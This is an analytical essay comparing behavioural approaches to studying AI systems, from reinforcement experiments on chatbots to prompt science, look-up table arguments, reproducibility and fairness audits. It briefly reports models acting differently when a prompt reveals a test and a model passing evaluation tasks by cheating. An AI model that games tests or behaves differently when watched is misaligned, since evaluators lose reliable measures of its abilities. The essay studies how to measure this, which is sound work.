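Lanovaz's most detailed proposal is an experiment on a chatbot that can see and hear. In Phase A, the experimenter says a made-up word at set times and keeps a neutral face. In Phase B, she says the same word, but smiles whenever the chatbot does something within two seconds, such as moving or saying "hi". This is a reversal design, so she then returns to Phase A and preferably to Phase B again. The results below are invented.

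| Phase | Experimenter's reaction to a response | Words followed by a response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral face | 10% |
| B | Smile | 60% |
| A | Neutral face | 15% |
| B | Smile | 65% |

If she had stopped after the first two phases, she could not have ruled out that the chatbot was simply becoming more active over time. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when its activity fell just as the smiles stopped and rose again when they resumed. She could then delay the smile or give it less often, and repeat the experiment in other places or with chatbots that have had different experiences.

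The design needs one more comparison. Phase B differs from Phase A in two ways: the experimenter smiles, and her smiles depend on what the chatbot does. A chatbot that becomes more active around cheerful people would produce the same table without having learned anything. To rule this out, she could add a phase with the same number of smiles at random times.

Lanovaz favours experiments on single machines because two machines with the same program can start with different random parameters and then encounter different surroundings. An average over many machines could hide such differences. If half of them responded more after a smile and half responded less, the average might not change.

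Behaviour analysts need reversals partly because they cannot copy a pigeon. With a machine, the experimenter could improve on a reversal by making two identical copies, smiling at only one, and comparing them. If the chatbot kept responding after the smiles stopped, that would spoil a reversal but not this comparison.

She would also have to find out what kind of learning she was observing. Even a chatbot with fixed parameters can adapt within a conversation, because the prompt includes the earlier messages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), notes that learning during use is becoming more important relative to learning during training. If the effect of the smiles disappeared in a new conversation, it probably came from the prompt. If it persisted, the chatbot must have stored something elsewhere, for example in its parameters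 or in a file of notes.

A behavioural experiment can reveal something about a machine's mechanism, but it is easier to design if the experimenter already knows something about the machine. Lanovaz assumes, for example, that engineers have programmed the chatbot to treat a smile as a reward. Without knowing this about its internals, the experimenter might spend weeks trying to reward a machine with smiles when it cannot tell a smile from a frown.

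### Which behaviour is worth studying?

Lanovaz considers a machine's behaviour relevant only if scientists do not know in advance what pattern of responses to expect, so he excludes the keyboard and the random number generator. But he also writes that the science should aim for prediction and control. If it succeeds, the behaviour that scientists have learned to predict will no longer be relevant by his criterion.

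Behaviour can be unpredictable before a study and predictable after it, so this is not a contradiction. But it does make the boundaries of the field rather odd. An engineer at Netflix may know exactly how its recommendations respond to a viewer's choices, while a researcher at a university does not. The same behaviour would then be relevant to the researcher but not to the engineer.

The criterion also excludes some very important behaviour. A lender that refuses every applicant is perfectly predictable, but a regulator would still want to know about it.

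One of Lanovaz's examples fits the criterion badly. He describes a robot that would teach children with autism to play by rewarding behaviour increasingly close to appropriate play. Before the robot meets any children, an adult would sit quietly and ignore it, then follow a script, playing more and more appropriately with occasional relapses. Researchers would count how many steps of the teaching procedure the robot carried out correctly. They would know in advance which responses they hoped to see and would be checking that these occurred. This kind of testing may well be the most useful part of his proposal.

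Lanovaz concedes that engineers can open and alter machines, unlike brains, and this complicates his other aim, control. A behaviour analyst who wants a child to play differently can only change the child's surroundings, whereas the care home could either reward its robot for weeks or ask the manufacturer for an update. Leaving a machine's internals to engineers is therefore only a division of labour, which is how Lanovaz presents it when he recommends that behaviour analysts and engineers work together.

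### Three other programmes

Rahwan and colleagues instead include mechanism among their four questions about behaviour, and compare their field to the study of animals in the wild, which draws on physiology as well as ecology. They also point out that AI researchers can dissect and modify their systems more easily and thoroughly than biologists can with many living things.

Rahwan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of study of a single machine. A within-machine study puts one machine in different conditions, for example by testing a program that scores prisoners for parole on data unlike those it learned from. A between-machine study puts different machines in the same condition, for example by placing the same advertisement on several platforms. Lanovaz's smile experiment is a within-machine study. They also want to study groups of machines, such as trading programs that together cause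 a sudden crash, and mixed groups of machines and people. These studies would often need randomised experiments and statistics on whole populations, which Lanovaz hardly discusses.

Machine psychology gives language models tasks that psychologists designed for people. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has sections on cooperation, moral judgement and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe. It treats behaviour and cognition in separate chapters, and one section compares how humans and machines arrive at similar behaviour. This separation is sensible because a language model may have read thousands of discussions of a theory of mind test, while a child who passes the test probably has not.

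Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that researchers should treat experiments with prompts as a behavioural science. They distinguish prompt science from prompt engineering, which only looks for the wording that works best on a particular task. Prompt science makes claims that tests could show to be false, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves a model's answers to maths questions. Anyone can test this on a new model or a new set of questions.

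| Programme | What researchers vary | Who studies the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Lanovaz | A machine's surroundings, including rewards | Engineers |
| Rahwan and colleagues | Surroundings, machines and groups | The same field, with computer scientists |
| Machine psychology | Tasks designed for people | Mostly other researchers |
| Holtzman and Tan | Prompts | Specialists whose work complements prompting |

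### What experiments with prompts have found

One of the best examples that Holtzman and Tan cite concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cat" becomes "fdw". McCoy and others (2024) found that a language model handled shifts of one, three and thirteen, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts. It could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding.

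Someone who knew only the rules of the cipher would not have predicted this, because a shift of four is no harder than a shift of three. McCoy and others expected such errors because language models learn by predicting text, so they should do better at what is common in that text. To predict this, they needed to know how the model had learned, but not what each neuron did. Their expectation also covered a whole class of inputs, which makes it more useful for prediction than an explanation of one wrong answer.

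Holtzman and Tan see a similar use for models' sensitivity to small changes in wording. It annoys users, but it lets a researcher change one detail at a time and learn which ones affect the response. In the CHIVE study, for example, researchers traced a mistake to two parameter names without looking inside the model.

They argue that prompting has produced most of the important discoveries about what language models can do, while work on the internals has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. They attribute prompting's low reputation partly to an aesthetic preference for mathematics and for methods that examine a model's internals. This may be true, but most of their examples show that a model *can* do something. Knowing that a phrase improves accuracy on average does not explain why the model got a particular question wrong.

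Holtzman and Tan consider prompting and mechanistic interpretability complementary, and explain why using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The levels cover what a system does and why, which steps and representations it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. They think prompting is best for studying the first level and mechanistic interpretability for the last, and that both can help with the second.

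### Does prediction require knowledge of the inside?

Psychologists had a version of this dispute long before language models existed. Skinner published a book on language in 1957. In a review two years later, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that predicting what a complex organism will do requires knowing its internal structure as well as its surroundings. Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner in 1970, replying that complex behaviour does not necessarily need a complex theory of what goes on inside. Skinner also objected that explanations in terms of mental states were unscientific. Moore (1984), in *A Cognitivist Reply To Behaviorism*, argued that cognitive theories could refer to mental states and still meet his objections.

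Chomsky's claim is too strong as a general rule for machines. Without examining any internals, researchers have predicted the average loss of large models from smaller ones, and many successes on individual questions from what each question demands. In the CHIVE study, access to descriptions of a model's activations did not improve predictions. But MacCorquodale's reply is only partly encouraging. Rule 30 is simple enough to state in a few lines, yet nobody knows a shortcut for predicting its centre cell.

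A related objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates his aunt Bertha's conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that such a table could reproduce any finite function, including one that a person computes by thinking. Someone who observed only the replies could not tell whether they came from a table or from thinking.

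Such a table would be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the problem can arise even if a machine does not store a complete table. Researchers who studied small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, worked out exactly how one of them did it. The network turned each addition into a rotation around a circle. According to Holtzman and Tan, later studies found that networks can also learn other methods for the same task.

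If two networks give the same answer to every possible input, their internal differences don't matter for predicting those answers, but they matter a great deal for explaining how each network works. In practice, researchers see the answers to only some inputs, and two networks that agree on all of these may disagree on the next.

Experimenters can therefore choose inputs on which the proposed mechanisms should differ. Yetman discusses two experiments that test whether language models merely look up what they have memorised. In one, Li and others (2023) trained a small model on records of the board game Othello. The records listed only the moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", without the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, the model continued a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the possible games. On ordinary games, including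 positions it could not have seen, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time.

In the other, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a model 60 examples of colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, together with the three numbers computers use for each colour. When they asked about colours from another part, the right name was among the model's three most probable answers in 34% of cases. The model could still have been relying on memory, since the internet has many lists of colour codes. So they systematically changed which name went with which code, but kept the relative positions of the colours the same. The model did just as well, with 36%. When they matched names and codes at random, it managed only 13%.

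| Test | Familiar pairings or complete data | Altered pairings or missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Othello moves | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| Right colour among the top three | 34% | 36% |

These results, obtained from behaviour alone, make it very implausible that the model uses a simple look-up table. Yetman concedes, however, that such tests do not strictly prove which mechanism a model uses. A defender of the look-up view could propose a fuzzy table that also covers similar inputs. If the table lists "chaton" as the French for "kitten", it might also translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" as "chaton", because "kitty" and "kitten" share several pairs of letters.

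Yetman replies that a table which sorts words by their features already represents those features, so it is not a real alternative. That may be right, but the disagreement is now about what to call a mechanism, which more tests of the model's behaviour will not settle.

### Behaviour that tests miss

No finite number of tests can prove that a machine never does something. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot contain no dangerous advice, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 does. A popular chatbot could still give dangerous advice in hundreds of conversations a day.

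Looking inside large models does not yet solve the problem, because attribution graphs leave out much of the computation and verifiers that can prove what a network will do still work only on small ones. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, points to another option from the design of aircraft and medical devices. Engineers in these fields start with properties that must always hold. For example, a plane's control surfaces must respond whenever the pilot moves a control. The engineers then add parts, such as a second motor, that preserve the property if something fails.

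A bank could do something similar with a lending network it does not understand, by writing a short program that sends every refusal to a loan officer before the applicant hears about it. The bank would then know that no applicant receives an automatic refusal, however strangely the network behaves. This works for properties that a simple program can check, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises all dangerous advice.

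Tests can also mislead because some models respond differently when something in the prompt reveals that they are being tested. A large number of clean results can therefore give false reassurance. Using prompts from real conversations, as the CHIVE researchers did, makes this less likely. Holtzman and Tan write that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", which makes them easier to study than people. A model with fixed parameters does not remember earlier experiments, but some models still react to signs of a test in the current prompt.

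### Results that outlast a model

Companies often replace a language model before other researchers can replicate a study of it. A psychologist can repeat a forty-year-old experiment on people today, but somebody who studied a commercial chatbot last year may no longer have access to it. The new version may have the same name but respond differently.

Lanovaz suggests that scientists should think of each algorithm as a species. Machines that run the same algorithm differ only in their starting conditions, including the data engineers gave them, and in what they have encountered since. A finding might then hold for the whole species even if individual machines differ.

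The analogy has a serious problem when applied to language models. Most of them have similar architectures and training programs, so by Lanovaz's definition many belong to nearly the same species. Nearly all the differences between their responses would then come from what he calls starting conditions. A researcher could therefore predict very little about a model's answers from its species, although a species should make such predictions easier.

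A better reply, from Holtzman and Tan, is that some effects, such as the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, have held up across many families of models once the models were large enough. They argue that testing an effect on several models is a good way to find out whether it is general. A researcher could therefore treat a particular model as one case and the general effect as the result. This helps much less with explaining a single response. Studying a chatbot's successor may not show why the chatbot refused someone's request last year.

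Researchers also have to specify what they tested. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and stores its notes. Two agents with the same model can behave differently if their harnesses differ, so a study that reports only the model's name doesn't fully describe the agent it tested.

Kroll argues that the lack of reproducibility is a choice. Computers are deterministic, and engineers can record the random numbers and other conditions needed to repeat a result. He considers it malpractice not to make a system reproducible when it should be. He is right that a company could keep old models and detailed records, but outside researchers cannot make this choice for it. They can instead study open models, whose parameters they can store themselves, although these models may differ from the commercial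 ones most people use.

Studying commercial systems can also get researchers into legal trouble. Rahwan and colleagues noted in 2019 that an experiment may require fake accounts, which break a platform's terms of service. It was unclear, they wrote, whether this could lead to civil or criminal penalties in the United States. A ban on fake accounts could therefore prevent a behavioural study that would be technically easy to run.

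### Deciding what counts as a response

Before measuring behaviour, researchers have to decide which events count as the same behaviour. In Lanovaz's smile experiment, moving and saying "hi" both count as responses. If the chatbot moved less after a smile but spoke more, the total might not change, and the experimenter would conclude that smiles had no effect.

This problem also exists in research on animals. Scientists increasingly use machine learning to divide recordings of animals into separate behaviours, partly to avoid relying on human categories. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, warns that these programs can contain the assumptions they are meant to avoid, and so influence what counts as behaviour.

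How evaluators count cheating can greatly change their measurement of a model. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

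Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to half. Success often declines slowly as tasks get longer, so modest differences in the rate can change the horizon a lot.

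Which of these figures is correct depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure, but it might count as success for someone worried about what the model could achieve if nobody stopped it from cheating. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting each kind of behaviour separately, as well as the total. The dispute over error-incoherence was similar, since critics objected less to the measurements than to the researchers' name for them.

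### Judging a machine by its purpose

Kroll thinks that people who call computer systems inscrutable overlook the human decisions behind them. Somebody built each system for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use. We can ask what the purpose was, why the makers chose the design and how they tested it, even if nobody can trace how the system produced a particular response.

Kroll gives the example of online advertising. It is hard to say why a system showed a particular advertisement to a particular person, but companies measure how many people click, so they still spend a lot of money on such systems. He thinks anyone this confident in a system must have reasons, which outsiders should be able to examine.

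Accuracy alone does not make a system fit for its purpose. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed applicants usually repay their loans. This might be true of past borrowers, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up once they knew. Kroll would reject the model for this reason. A reviewer could find the problem without looking inside the model, by changing only the description of an applicant's clothes and running it again.

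Kroll also recommends measuring outcomes for whole groups. He cites ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this follows mathematically, because the groups had different arrest rates and the tool's designers wanted a score to mean the same risk for everyone.

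Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores are arrested again, whichever group they belong to. In a group where 50 of every 100 people are arrested again, 75 must have high scores, because 60% of 75 plus 20% of 25 is 50. In a group where 40 of every 100 are arrested again, 50 must have high scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, out of 100 | 50 | 40 |
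| High scores | 75 | 50 |
| High scores but not arrested again | 30 | 20 |
| Share of those not arrested again who had high scores | 30 of 50, or 60% | 20 of 60, or 33% |

This explains the disparity without any information about how the tool calculates its scores. A network with billions of parameters would produce the same table if its scores had the same meaning for both groups. The table does not explain why the tool gave a particular defendant a high score, but it may be more important than that explanation to a court deciding whether to use the tool.

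Kroll's argument works best for machines with a narrow purpose. A bank can specify what a lending model should do and check whether the model does it. People use a general chatbot to write letters, diagnose illnesses and plan holidays, and its makers cannot test it for uses they have not thought of. Kroll would probably reply that a company should then not present the chatbot as suitable for everything. But this would move much of the testing to the hospitals and banks that adopt the chatbot, which know far less than its makers about how it was trained.

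He also makes it too easy to dismiss requests for individual explanations. He doubts that a right to an explanation would help people much, since an explanation can be plausible and wrong, and he would rather make companies disclose their assumptions and tests. The refused applicant might accept that the lender makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers it replaced, but she would still want to know whether a debt of 9 instead of 10 would have got her a referral. The bank could answer that without understanding the network, by changing that number on her form and rerunning the model.
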